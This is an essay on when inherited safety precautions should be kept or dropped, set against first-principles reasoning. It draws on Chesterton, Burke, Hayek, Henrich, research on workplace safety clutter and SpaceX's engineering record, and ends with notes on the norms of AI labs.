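# Inherited safety practice and first-principles reasoning in AI development

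## What an inherited precaution is, and two ways to be wrong about one

An inherited precaution is a safety rule, device or habit that people take over from earlier practice rather than work out for themselves. Most precautions in a mature trade are inherited. An electrician fits the fuse that the wiring code prescribes and a pharmacist has a colleague check the dose, but neither derives the rule from physics or from statistics on human error. Inheriting precautions saves effort and lets people benefit from accidents that happened to others. But many people who follow a precaution cannot say what it is for, so they cannot easily judge whether they still need it.

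The problem becomes pressing when people build a technology that has no settled practice of its own, as the companies that develop advanced AI systems (AI labs) are doing. They can borrow from older trades, or they can use first-principles reasoning, which means deriving a design or rule from basic facts and goals without taking existing practice as a starting point. A bridge designer who works this way calculates how thick a girder must be from the weight of the traffic and the strength of the steel, while a more conventional colleague looks up what similar bridges have. The calculation may show that the customary girder is twice as thick as it needs to be. But it may also leave out a hazard such as wind, in which case the design will not account for that hazard, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal the omission.

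### Chesterton's fence

The best-known advice on inherited precautions comes from *The Thing*, a 1929 book of essays by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. He describes a fence or gate across a road. One reformer sees no use in it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses and tells him to go away and think, adding that he may be allowed to destroy the fence only once he can explain its use. *Taking a Fence Down*, by the Society of G.K. Chesterton, traces the passage to the chapter "The Drift from Domesticity", in which Chesterton was defending the family home. Later readers turned the parable into a general rule, known as Chesterton's fence, that nobody should remove an arrangement until they know why it was put there.

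Chesterton asks only that reformers learn a fence's purpose before removing it. He lists three findings that could justify removal: the purpose was bad, it has since become bad, or the fence no longer serves it. On his account, Joan of Arc had a better right than most to go without skirts because she knew why women wore them. The passage therefore does not support keeping everything forever, a point that Farnam Street's popular summary, *Chesterton's Fence*, also stresses. By default, though, the fence stays while the reformer does not know its purpose, and the person who wants it gone has to do the research. The one-line version that John F. Kennedy wrote in a notebook in 1945 includes this default but omits the three grounds for removal.

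The default rests on an argument from probability. People build fences deliberately, so somebody presumably had a reason, and a reformer who can see none has probably overlooked something. This is sensible, but the reason may have been a poor one or had nothing to do with safety. Some useful practices may also have developed without anyone ever having the reason for them in mind.

Researchers who study culture call a practice opaque when its followers cannot explain, or wrongly explain, how it produces its benefit. According to *Opaque Social Instruments*, a paper on prehistoric symbolic objects, people copy their group's procedures faithfully even when nobody can explain why a step is necessary. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a paper on laboratory studies of cultural evolution, describes experiments in which chains of participants modify and pass on things like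 paper airplanes and baskets. Some studies in this field found that performance improved over the "generations" because participants copied whatever had succeeded, even though they did not understand why it worked. Outside the laboratory, the standard example is the processing of cassava, a root that can poison people who eat it unprepared. When a practice has this kind of history, a reformer trying to pass Chesterton's test could go on thinking indefinitely, because nobody ever knew why the practice worked.

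### Whether anyone knows the reason

Much therefore depends on what people know about a precaution. The reason for it may be on record, people may have forgotten it, or there may never have been a good one.

When the reason for a precaution is on record, a newcomer can check whether it still holds. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require services to compare each new password with a blocklist of common and stolen ones, and explain how long the list has to be. The list protects against guessing, and a separate rule limits the number of failed guesses, so the list need only cover the passwords an attacker would try before reaching the limit. A reader who knows this can work out that if a service removes the limit, its short blocklist is no longer adequate.

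A precaution is harder to judge when the reason for it has been lost, because that reason may or may not still apply. *Chesterton's Fence vs The Onion in the Varnish*, an online essay, retells a story from *The Periodic Table* by the chemist and writer Primo Levi. Levi came across a varnish recipe that called for raw onion, with no explanation. He later learned that varnish makers had once used the onion to test the temperature, because it fried when the mixture was hot enough. Thermometers made the onion unnecessary, but it stayed in the recipe.

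Fogbank, the code name of a secret material in American thermonuclear warheads, is the opposite case. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts that the plant that made it closed after the last warhead of one series left production in 1989. When the government decided in 2000 to make more, most of the people who had done the work were no longer available, so a new team reconstructed the process from historical records. The new process gave a purer product, but the existing warheads depended on an impurity in the original, and the team had to revise the process to put it back. The government did not have a certified process again until 2008, and Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* puts the cost of the final year's effort at $69 million. The impurity was a matter of production rather than safety, but before anyone investigated, little distinguished it from the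 onion, since both were oddities in an old recipe that a cleaner process would leave out.

Some inherited practices never had a good reason. Most folk medicine is ineffective or worse, according to *The Agential View of Misfortune*, and people find this hard to notice because many patients recover in spite of the wrong treatment and some die in spite of the right one. Precautions are hard to judge for a similar reason, because an accident that does not happen looks the same whether or not the precaution prevented it. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* reports that, in experiments on cultural evolution, groups improve their solutions more slowly when results are noisy or arrive late. A society's success in one area also does not show that its practices in another area work. *When Rituals Fail* points out that the traditional societies that learned to make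 poisonous plants edible also kept medical practices that did nothing or did harm.

For *Decluttering Safety* (2025), Lim, Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 people from the Australian construction industry, including contractors, clients, regulators and union representatives. Some described paperwork that firms produce mainly to protect themselves from legal liability. Chesterton's wiser reformer would easily find out why such paperwork exists, but serving that purpose doesn't make workers safer.

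### The two errors

Someone who does not know what a precaution does may mistakenly drop one that works or keep one that does not. These mistakes differ in their consequences and in how quickly people discover them.

Suppose a check costs $100 per run and prevents an accident that would otherwise happen once in 10,000 runs and cost $5 million. On average, the check prevents $500 in losses per run, five times what it costs. A team that drops it and does 100 runs still has a 99% chance of seeing no accident and saving $10,000. After 1,000 runs, the chance of no accident is still about 90%. Most teams that drop the check will therefore see apparent evidence that they were right, and a few will lose $5 million. Now suppose instead that the check does nothing. A team that keeps it loses $100 on every run, and no single loss is large enough to make anyone investigate.

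So dropping a working precaution is often a rare but severe error, while keeping a useless one is a common but minor one. There is probably also a selection effect in which precautions people forget the reasons for. They seldom forget the reasons for precautions against common harms, because anyone who skips one soon learns what it was for. The precautions whose purpose people forget tend to be those against rare events and those that never did anything, and everyday experience is a poor way to tell the two apart.

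Experience may actively mislead people about rare losses. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, review experiments in which people choose between gambles after either reading the odds or clicking buttons and watching the payoffs. When offered, in writing, a choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, most people accept the certain loss, which is slightly better on average. People who have learned the same odds from experience mostly take the gamble, as if they gave the rare loss too little weight. When the rare outcome had a probability of 5% or lower, choices differed between the two ways of learning by an average of 13.3 percentage points.

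*Toward a general theoretical framework for judgment and decision-making* links this pattern to the workplace, where people with repeated feedback behave as if the accident will not happen to them. This would help to explain why safety rules need so much enforcement. However, gambles for small sums are very different from an industrial disaster. A disaster is also both rare and extreme, and researchers have generally studied rare outcomes and extreme outcomes separately, as *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* notes.

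Useless precautions pile up. A consultant told Lim and colleagues that firms add to their safety documents after every incident and near miss and never take anything out, until the instructions for one job run to 20, 30 or 50 pages. A regulator suggested that managers fear being blamed if they change an old policy and an accident follows. Keeping the policy carries no comparable risk for them. Each addition is a small burden, but together they can make work less safe. One contractor reported weeks in which administration took up perhaps 70% of the time, leaving 30% for looking at the actual site, and another participant complained that the clutter obscures the hazards that could kill people. However, these are the views of 18 people in a study with industry funding, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of removing the supposed clutter remain untested.

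The asymmetry also has exceptions. Some inherited practices do active harm, as some folk remedies did, and keeping those is the dangerous choice. Dropping a working precaution may also do very little harm if the resulting failure shows quickly and people can restore the precaution.

### Where AI labs' norms come from

AI labs draw their safety norms from safety-critical engineering, computer security and the AI field's own short history. The oldest norms come from engineers of bridges, aircraft and nuclear plants. They include the factor of safety (the load a part can bear divided by the load its designers expect) and the interlock (a device that physically prevents a machine from entering a dangerous state). Engineers also developed hazard analysis (a systematic search, before operation, for ways a system could cause harm) and the safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a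 system is acceptably safe for a stated use). Computer security contributes habits for dealing with an intelligent adversary, such as isolation and giving each program only the access it needs. For an AI lab, isolation means running a model where it cannot reach the internet or other systems. The most prominent norm that the AI field wrote for itself is the frontier safety framework, a company's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses.

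How much people know about a norm depends partly on where it came from. Engineering precautions often have accident reports behind them, but the accidents involved boilers and aircraft, and how far the reasons apply to a language model is debatable. Computer security rules change faster. Many organisations used to make their staff change passwords on a fixed schedule. NIST now forbids services under its guidelines to require this, and tells them to force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. The people who wrote the AI labs' own norms are mostly still around to explain them, but there has been little time to see how well those norms work.

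A lab may never adopt a norm, or it may adapt, drop or restore one. For example, one norm is isolation, which means testing models without an internet connection. A lab that has always tested its models with a live connection never adopted the norm. A lab that lets a model reach a short list of approved sites has adapted it. A lab that used to cut the connection and then stopped has dropped the norm, and if it later cuts the connection again, it has restored it.

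A lab takes down a fence in Chesterton's sense only when it drops a norm it once followed. If it never adopted the norm, its staff may not have known that a neighbouring trade had one, in which case the fault is ignorance more than haste. Adapting a norm takes a good deal of knowledge, because people must know a rule's purpose to reliably preserve it while changing the rule's form. Restoring a norm is some evidence that the lab came to regret dropping it, but outside pressure or a new generation of more dangerous systems can also lead a lab to restore one.

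People disagree about what a lab should do when nobody is sure whether a precaution works. Some would keep a precaution that nobody can explain, because they see its survival as evidence that it does some good. Others, who favor rebuilding from fundamentals, would keep only the precautions whose purpose the lab can state and defend. A third, more empirical position is that a lab should change a precaution only on measured evidence of what the change does, because neither age nor argument settles whether the precaution works.

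## The case for keeping precautions that nobody can explain

The argument for keeping a precaution that nobody can explain comes mostly from writers on politics and culture. They had governments, laws, farming and food in mind rather than machines, and each supplied only part of the argument. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Failure has filtered old practices. Groups without the useful ones did worse, so the practices that survive are better than a random selection would be.
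2. Nobody ever wrote down much of the knowledge that these practices contain.
3. A precaution that works hides the harm it prevents.
4. A mistaken removal may be impossible to reverse.

If all this is true, a precaution may well be useful even though nobody can explain how or has ever seen it prevent anything. Removing it to find out would not be safe, so people should keep it until they have good evidence against it.

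### What survival is evidence of

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, his 1790 attack on the revolutionaries, Edmund Burke calls each person's "private stock of reason" small and says people would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". A custom may reflect the experience of many people over centuries, which covers far more cases than one person sees. Burke adds that governing takes more experience than anyone can gain in a lifetime.

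The economist Friedrich Hayek argues in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* that competition between groups builds experience into customs and eliminates bad practices. People adopt a practice by accident or for reasons unrelated to its benefits, and it survives because it helps their group prevail over others. The members need not know what the practice does for them.

Chesterton presumed that whoever put up the fence had a purpose, but Hayek thinks it is a mistake to infer that somebody created an institution for a purpose just because it exists. He associates this mistake with "constructivist rationalism", the belief that all social institutions are, and ought to be, deliberately designed. On his account, a precaution could deserve to stay even if the person who introduced it had a foolish reason or none.

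The anthropologist Joseph Henrich also relies on filtering, and describes how it could work among individuals. People copy the more successful, prestigious and healthy members of their community, often without knowing which habits produced the success, and the helpful habits spread over generations. In his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, he concludes that natural selection favoured people who often trusted inherited practice over their own intuitions and experience.

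*The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016) argues that this premise needs more support than Henrich gives it. The paper asks why copying should build up practices that are good for people rather than merely pleasant or easy to spread. It sketches a possible answer: if prestigious or older people tend to use better tools, those who copy them will spread better tools without being able to tell good tools from bad ones. The tendency can be weak, but it has to exist. It could easily be missing for safety rules, because other firms may imitate a rich company whose wealth has nothing to do with its safety record.

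### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Michael Oakeshott's *Rationalism in Politics* (1947) argues that people cannot state everything they know, which anyone who demands a stated reason for every precaution assumes they can. What Oakeshott calls technical knowledge can be written down as rules and learned from a book, as British drivers learn from the Highway Code. Practical knowledge exists only in use, and people acquire it by working alongside someone who has it, as a scientist does in learning to notice when a technique is misleading him. Every skilled activity needs both, but the "Rationalist" whom Oakeshott criticises counts only the technical kind as knowledge. A better manual could not replace practical knowledge because, as an article from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) explains, any rules for interpreting its rules would need interpreting too.

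The political scientist James C. Scott makes a related argument about states in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He uses the Greek word *metis* for knowledge that comes from local experience. In a passage reproduced by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, he describes it as practical skill and acquired intelligence in responding to constantly changing surroundings. Governments instead want things they can count and compare, such as standard weights and identity numbers. As the blog The Scholar's Stage summarises it, much of what makes a society succeed is unspoken and looks purposeless from outside, so it is the first thing lost when a state imposes order.

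However, the disasters Scott describes required more than ignorance of local practice. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (Understanding Society, 2010) quotes his list of four conditions for large-scale social engineering: a society that officials can survey, an ideology of scientific planning, an authoritarian state and a civil society too weak to resist. A team that changes a precaution in its own workshop and has to live with the result is in a very different position.

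Oakeshott and Scott both rely on the premise about unwritten knowledge, which is a better reason to keep experienced staff, whose skills are hard to write down, than to keep a particular rule. A rule that two people must approve every change is easy to write down, though the reason for it may be missing. A defender of unexplained rules has to rely instead on Hayek, who holds that people succeed partly because those around them obey "rules whose purpose or origin we often do not know".

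Hayek also writes that an engineer needs all the data and full control over the materials, whereas nobody can know all the facts on which success in society depends. His argument should therefore be weakest for a simple machine that its designers fully understand, and stronger for a system so complicated that nobody knows everything that affects it.

### Harm that stays hidden

Henrich's main example of a hidden harm is the poison in bitter cassava. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, then leave the solid part for two days before baking it. The work takes up about a quarter of the women's day. Henrich imagines a mother who tries to work out which steps she needs. She concludes that the aim is to remove the bitter taste, finds that a much shorter process does so, and saves hours of work. Boiling alone would remove or reduce the bitterness and prevent immediate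 symptoms such as vomiting. But years or decades later, her family begins to show signs of chronic cyanide poisoning. She had found a way to remove the taste but was wrong about what the procedure was for. Watching the neighbours would not have helped her, since they all follow the full procedure and hardly any of them fall ill.

Burke saw a similar difficulty in politics. He warned that the effects of a change may take a long time to appear, that promising schemes often end badly, and that a state's prosperity may depend on causes that at first look trivial. He is also the main source for the premise about irreversibility. He thought a frenzied crowd could destroy more in half an hour than careful people could build in a century. Know-how can also be slow to rebuild. Henrich reports that the Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the early 17th century without the Amazonian processing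 methods, and that effective methods have since emerged in only some places. But some changes are much easier to reverse than others. A factory can put back a guard rail in an afternoon, although it cannot undo an injury that happens while the rail is missing.

Because the possible loss is so large, the defender does not have to believe that most old precautions work. The $100 check, for example, saves an average of $500 per run if it works, so it is worth keeping if the chance that it works is above one in five. If the accident could destroy the company, the threshold would be lower still. But this reasoning can justify almost any ritual, because somebody can imagine a catastrophe so large that even a tiny chance of preventing it outweighs the cost. The defender therefore needs the premise about filtering, which gives some reason to think that an old practice is more likely to work than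 an arbitrary ritual.

### When the records are gone

Chesterton's rule would require keeping a precaution forever, however burdensome, if the records have disappeared and the people who knew the reason have died. The less people know about a precaution, the harder the rule makes it to challenge. The Scholar's Stage, though sympathetic to Henrich, concedes that many customs may be random leftovers and that "we have no way to tell" these from the useful ones.

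Burke thought this would seldom be a problem, because thinkers who look for the "latent wisdom" in an old prejudice usually find it. But people who look for a reason may find a false one. When Henrich and his colleagues asked women in Fiji which sea creatures they avoided during pregnancy, their answers were highly consistent. When asked why, many did not know, and others gave widely varying reasons, such as that eating shark would give the baby rough skin. Henrich suspected that some had made up a reason because he had asked for one.

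A demand for reasons can therefore backfire. Somebody supplies a bad reason, a critic refutes it, and people drop a practice that was useful for a different reason. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, an essay on Henrich's book, imagines a clever Fijian girl who realizes the story about shark skin is false, breaks the taboo and has a child with birth defects.

A better reply to the objection is to stop looking for the original reason. If Hayek is right that practices survive because of effects nobody intended, even a complete archive might not contain the reason that matters. A reformer needs to know what the precaution does now, which people can investigate without the records. This reply makes the position more reasonable but also weaker, because the defender now has to say how much study of the precaution's present effects would be enough.

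### Harmful customs

The same premises would also have justified keeping many customs that hurt people. Burke was defending a hereditary crown and the landed wealth of bishops and monasteries. As the University of Notre Dame essay notes, a process that selects for survival and reproduction does not necessarily favour practices that are more moral, truthful, pleasant or efficient.

A custom can also survive because people punish those who doubt it. Slate Star Codex lists ways of stopping people from questioning tradition among the most important parts of any culture, such as the belief that anyone who doesn't conform is probably a witch. The essay treats these as ways of protecting useful practices from clever people. But a custom protected this way could survive without doing any good, so its survival is weaker evidence that it works.

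Defenders can answer that they favour practices whose effects are unknown, not practices known to be harmful. Hayek himself treated tradition as open to criticism. In the third volume of his work he proposed a "radical departure from established tradition" in constitutional design, which he said had first required a critical re-examination of current beliefs. Lemieux (2022), in *F.A. Hayek*, recalls that Hayek had earlier written a postscript called "Why I Am Not a Conservative", but adds that readers of the later work might find him more conservative than he had announced.

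Anyone who calls a custom harmful needs a standard that does not come from the custom itself. Cato Unbound's *The Light “Between the Lines” Is Doing All the Work* (2009) makes this point against Hayek with the example of a closed community that will not let its members leave. Anyone who defends their right to leave is applying a general principle of justice, not just deferring to rules that nobody understands. Oakeshott, quoted by FEE, criticised Hayek from the other side for turning the defence of custom into a doctrine of its own, "a plan to resist all planning". The problem is milder for safety precautions than for social customs, because nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths and injuries are better. People disagree mostly about whether a precaution achieves this and whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

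### Traditions that were once new

Every old practice was once new, and the rules that reformers introduce become traditions too. Burke accepted this about governments, writing that long usage "mellows" regimes that began in violence "into legality". He objected that France's new assembly had hardly a year of such usage, but by that reasoning it could have gained authority simply by lasting. Age alone therefore cannot settle whether an old precaution is better than a reformer's proposed replacement.

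A defender of an unexplained precaution can treat its age as only a rough guide to how many chances it has had to fail. Suppose a hazard strikes any given site about once a century. If one site has followed a rule for ten years, there is roughly a 90% chance that the hazard has never occurred there in that time, so the rule's survival is almost no evidence that it works. If a hundred sites have followed the rule for ten years, the hazard has probably occurred about ten times among them.

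Past conditions also have to resemble present ones. The Scholar's Stage points out that modern societies change so fast that the conditions that made a new tradition useful may be gone by the time it arises. A young technology will therefore have few traditions of its own that deserve much deference. Rules from older fields deserve deference only to the extent that the old conditions still hold.

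### What a defender would accept as grounds for removal

The writers behind this position allowed for practices to change. Burke held that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself, and Oakeshott thought confusing the traditional with the changeless was the Rationalist's mistake. A defender of an unexplained precaution could accept removing it if the hazard no longer exists, or if the precaution clearly does more harm than it could plausibly prevent. The defender would also give more weight to the judgment of people with long experience of the work than to an outsider's, but would not accept a long run without accidents as sufficient reason for removal.

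The case for removing a precaution is clearest when people have learned how it works and found something else that does the same job. Ancient Mexicans prevented a vitamin deficiency by soaking maize in a solution containing burnt seashells. According to Slate Star Codex, scientists developed an industrial version of the process after they identified the vitamins in 1937.

When nobody knows how a precaution works, Burke would advise changing only the faulty part and proceeding in small steps, using the result of each to guide the next. This works well when mistakes show up quickly. But Henrich's cassava-processing mother could follow this method, leaving out one step at a time and watching her family's health, and still notice nothing wrong for years. A defender who takes hidden harm seriously would therefore want either a trial long enough for the harm to appear or a measurement that detects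 it earlier, such as the amount of cyanide left in the food.

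## The case for rebuilding from fundamentals

People who favour first-principles reasoning ask whoever wants a rule to show that somebody needs it, whereas defenders of unexplained precautions ask reformers to show that a rule is useless before removing it. The first group puts the burden of proof on the rule's supporters partly because useless precautions pile up unnoticed. Over decades, a whole industry can come to accept prices that result from its customs rather than from physics.

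### Musk's five steps

The best-known method for working this way comes from Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Fortune (2023), drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, traces it to 2017 and 2018, when Tesla needed to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week to stay afloat and had no time to add production lines. The method became known as "the algorithm", and its steps have to come in this order:

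1. Question every requirement, and attach to it the name of the person who made it.
2. Delete every part or process step you can.
3. Simplify and optimise what remains.
4. Speed it up.
5. Automate it.

Explaining the first step to the interviewer Tim Dodd in 2021, Musk said that everyone's requirements are "definitely dumb" and that each needs a person's name because nobody can question a department. *Iteration at SpaceX*, a page in the software company GitLab's staff handbook, quotes his warning that requirements from smart people are particularly dangerous, since colleagues may not question them enough. Like Chesterton, Musk wants to know the reason for a thing before he decides what to do with it. But Chesterton expects the reformer to find the reason, while Musk expects it from the person who wants to keep the requirement, and he drops the requirement if nobody can give one.

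CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Reveals His 5-Step Engineering Protocol* (2021) reports that Musk thinks engineers have a strong tendency to add a part or step "in case we need it". To counter this, he sets a rule that people who do not "end up adding back at least 10%" of what they deleted have not deleted enough, in wording that *The Algorithm* quotes from Isaacson's book.

The quota makes sense if a wrong deletion costs little. Suppose a team deletes 100 parts, ten of which prove necessary. If each useless part was costing $10,000, and finding and restoring a necessary one costs $50,000, the team saves $900,000, spends $500,000 on its mistakes, and ends up $400,000 ahead. A cautious team that deletes only the 30 parts it is sure about makes no mistakes but saves $300,000.

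Musk's example is a set of fibreglass mats on top of the Model 3's battery pack, which were holding up production. By his account to Dodd, he first tried to automate the step that attached them, then to speed it up, and only later asked what the mats were for. The battery team said they reduced noise, and the noise team said they protected against fire. Tesla recorded the sound in cars with and without the mats, nobody could hear a difference, and Musk had the mats removed. The story shows why he wants a name on each requirement, since each team had assumed that the other needed the mats. However, the recordings tested only for noise, and Musk relied on the battery team's answer to conclude that the mats weren't needed for fire protection.

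### What SpaceX gained

Musk had reasoned this way about rockets long before the crisis at Tesla. He told *Wired* in 2012 that the metals and carbon fibre in a rocket came to about 2% of its price. The other 98% came from how the industry designed, built and used rockets, including its practice of throwing each one away after a single flight.

SpaceX lands and reuses the first stage, or booster, of its main rocket, the Falcon 9. According to Space Daily's *Falcon 9 booster B1067 was originally built around a goal* (2026), SpaceX originally wanted at least ten flights from a booster without major refurbishment. *SpaceX Just Proved Rocket Reuse Works Better Than Anyone Expected* (Mogg, 2026) reports that one booster has now completed a record 37th launch. That is close to the 39 missions the Space Shuttle Discovery flew in 27 years, but Space Daily advises care with the comparison. Discovery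 carried people into orbit and back, whereas a booster returns to Earth minutes after launch.

Launch costs also fell. Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA, calculated in 2018 that launching a kilogram into low orbit cost $18,500 on average between 1970 and 2000, and about $2,700 on a Falcon 9, a drop of 85%. The Falcon 9 figure is somewhat low because it divides the advertised price by the rocket's maximum load, which it can lift only if SpaceX doesn't recover the booster.

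In its May 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, SpaceX reports 98 launches in 2023 and 170 in 2025. Fortune (2026), citing the same filing, reports that Falcon missions succeed more than 99% of the time and that SpaceX has launched over 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023. The company credits "first-principles thinking", which it describes as rejecting industry assumptions and building from the laws of physics. It gives the same explanation for the speed and low cost of its AI computing centres. Its subsidiary xAI brought the first of these online in 122 days.

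This record does not show how much the method contributed. SpaceX first landed a booster in 2015, before Musk worked out the five steps at Tesla. The company also makes many of its own parts, and NASA shared the financial and technical risk of its early cargo flights. Cheap launches have not made rockets a profitable business either. SpaceX's space division lost $657 million in 2025, although the launch business brought in roughly $4.1 billion that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX’s Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026). The investor Tomasz Tunguz attributes the loss to the development of Starship, a much larger rocket. Even so, booster reuse is strong evidence that custom had kept the industry far from the physical limit.

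### How a whole field can stay wrong

In his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI safety researcher, gives three reasons why such wasteful customs can survive the competition that, on Hayek's account, should eliminate them. The people who could change a bad practice may gain nothing by doing so, or may even lose. Those who know it is bad may have no way to convince the people who decide. And a practice may depend on several groups at once, so that none of them can improve matters by changing alone.

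Yudkowsky gives the example of American babies who could not digest food. Hospitals fed them intravenously with a fat mixture based on soybean oil, and some died of liver damage, although doctors had published evidence for a fish-oil mixture that was already on sale in Europe. He argues that this could happen without anyone wanting it, because regulators, hospitals and doctors each responded to their own incentives, and none had enough reason or power to change the formula. The soybean mixture is one of many standard treatments that later evidence has called into question.

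His argument fits the rocket industry well. Governments often paid contractors their costs plus a fee, so a company that found a much cheaper design could end up earning less. If competition rewards expensive rockets, expensive habits will survive, and their survival is little evidence that anyone needs them. This is a serious problem for the claim that failure has filtered old practices, because the filter removes practices that fail the decision-makers, who may not be the people those practices are supposed to serve.

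But showing that a field can be wrong does not show that a particular outsider is right. Yudkowsky himself wants people to identify the faulty incentive and to check their own judgment with experiments and bets where they can. Faulty incentives can also leave a field with too few precautions rather than too many, because companies racing their rivals may profit from skipping precautions that mostly protect other people.

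### How safety work piles up

Research on workplace safety supplies evidence about precautions in particular. In 2018 Drew Rae, David Provan, David Weber and Sidney Dekker introduced the term safety clutter for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make the work itself any safer. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter* (2026), summarise the three mechanisms that the 2018 paper proposed:

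- **Duplication:** several activities do the same job. One supervisor described a crew that sat through identical hazard information in three meetings on one day, for a single task, according to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026).
- **Generalisation:** a rule spreads beyond the work it suits, as when office staff have to follow the protocols for high-risk fieldwork.
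- **Over-specification:** a simple practice grows into a detailed procedure.

The mechanisms can reinforce each other. An employers' representative told Lim and colleagues that nobody was reading firms' safety statements, which ran to 60 or 90 pages, so firms had added a short risk card while keeping the statements.

Rae and his co-authors, like the consultant whom Lim and colleagues interviewed, note that safety tasks are easier to add than to remove. Provan (2020) says in *Safety clutter and what to do about it* that when he asks people why they keep a safety activity they know to be ineffective, about two thirds mention legal liability and only a third mention the danger of removing real protection. This is the kind of incentive that Yudkowsky describes, since the managers who could drop a form are not the people who have to fill it in. The law may require less than people think. Provan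 cites a 2014 Deloitte report which found that companies impose about two thirds of their requirements on themselves.

The 2018 paper was mainly theoretical. *Should We Cut the Cards?* (Havinga, Shire and Rae, 2022) is a more direct test. It examined "Take 5" cards, which are checklists that workers complete before starting a task. The researchers observed and interviewed people on a large construction project while managers enforced the cards, made them optional or banned them. They found no evidence that the cards improved planning, made workers more attentive, taught them about hazards or helped the organisation manage hazards. Workers who believed in the cards tended to think they helped other people, at other times. The researchers concluded that the cards mainly relieve anxiety and create a record that can deflect blame later. However, they judged the cards by how people worked rather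 than by the number of accidents.

Provan had seen something similar at a mine that was proud of its cards. He and the staff went through a month's worth, about 8,000, and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job needed doing, so the worker did it and ticked the boxes.

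Provan also reports that in controlled trials, removing burdensome safety tasks led workers to act more safely on their own initiative and to comply better with the remaining rules. He gave no figures in his talk, and he runs a safety consultancy. The other evidence is mostly opinion. PSNet's *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value* (2023) describes a survey in which British and Australian healthcare staff named paperwork, duplication and scheduled rounds of patient checks as low-value safety practices. Raheemy and colleagues observed work on 11 building sites and recorded which activities practitioners considered wasteful, but they did not measure whether those activities prevented injuries.

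A mine in Papua New Guinea gives a reason for caution. Its managers told Provan that their pre-task card was useless because it was in English, which the workers didn't speak. He found that the supervisors, who spoke English, were sitting down with ten or twelve workers at a time, asking each about the job and writing the answers on the cards. Provan called it the best such conversation he had seen in 20 years. Havinga and colleagues trace one precursor of the card to mines in Quebec, where supervisors made rounds with a five-point list that included discussing a safety topic with the workers. Many workplaces later kept the card but dropped the discussion, while at this mine filling in the card still led to one. Musk's first step would not have saved the card, because the people responsible for it had no good reason to offer for keeping it.

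### A cheap part and a missing trench

SpaceX has gone without precautions that it turned out to need. On 28 June 2015, a Falcon 9 carrying cargo to the International Space Station broke up 139 seconds into the CRS-7 mission. Most likely, a strut snapped inside the upper stage's oxygen tank and released a bottle of helium, which shot upwards and burst the tank.

NASA's *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018) identifies a design error. SpaceX had used an industrial-grade steel part instead of an aerospace-grade one at the end of the strut, without adequately screening it, testing it properly under flight loads, or following the manufacturer's recommendation to use a factor of safety of four. SpaceX could still have learned the reason for this precaution by asking the manufacturer. The report also found that SpaceX had disregarded a manufacturer's advice to specify pre-stretched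 wire ropes elsewhere in the rocket, although the ropes did not cause the accident.

SpaceX blamed a defect in the material. Musk told reporters that a strut certified to bear 10,000 pounds of force had failed at 2,000, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA releases summary of investigation into SpaceX’s 2015 launch failure* (2018). NASA's team accepted that a defect was possible, but thought that damage during manufacture or a mistake in installation was just as credible. If Musk's figures are right, the recommended safety factor of four might not have saved the rocket, because it would still have allowed a load of 2,500 pounds, more than the weak strut could take. Only testing the individual parts would reliably have caught the weak strut. Aerospace-grade parts cost more partly because suppliers do more of this checking, so a company that switches to cheaper ones has to do it itself.

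Earlier flights had not exposed the mistake. SpaceX said in a statement carried by SpaceNews that every earlier Falcon 9 had flown with the same struts. None of those 18 flights had a comparable failure, but a fault that destroys one rocket in twenty has about a 40% chance of causing no failures in 18 flights. According to Digital Trends, Musk suggested that the run of successes had made the company complacent.

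The other failure involved a precaution that SpaceX openly left out. Large launch pads usually have a flame diverter, which steers the exhaust away from the rocket and the ground, and many also spray water to absorb heat and sound. SpaceX built its first Starship pad in Texas without either. Musk had written in 2020 that he hoped to do without a diverter, but that this might be a mistake.

On 20 April 2023 the first complete Starship took off from this pad, and the exhaust from its 33-engine booster dug a crater beneath the launch mount. The US Fish and Wildlife Service reported chunks of concrete thousands of feet away and a cloud of pulverised concrete that spread up to 6.5 miles. The rocket lost control and blew up about four minutes after launch, although Musk said he saw no sign that debris had seriously damaged the engines. SpaceX then installed a water-cooled steel plate, which protected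 the pad during the next launch that November. It built its second pad at the site with a flame trench.

### What an uncrewed test buys

Defenders of SpaceX reply that nobody was on board and that a failed test can teach engineers more than another year of calculations. Some conditions are very hard to reproduce on the ground, so a company that insists on certainty before it flies may wait a long time for information that one flight would provide.

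The development of booster landings best supports this reply. SpaceX practised on boosters that had already done their job and would have been left to fall into the sea by other companies. Several crashed before the first success in December 2015, but the crashes did not harm customers' satellites, which were already on their way to orbit. SpaceX can also limit the damage to customers as it pushes boosters to higher flight counts. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to launch Starlink mission on a Falcon booster’s record-breaking 37th flight* (2026) describes one such flight, which was a mission for SpaceX's own satellites.

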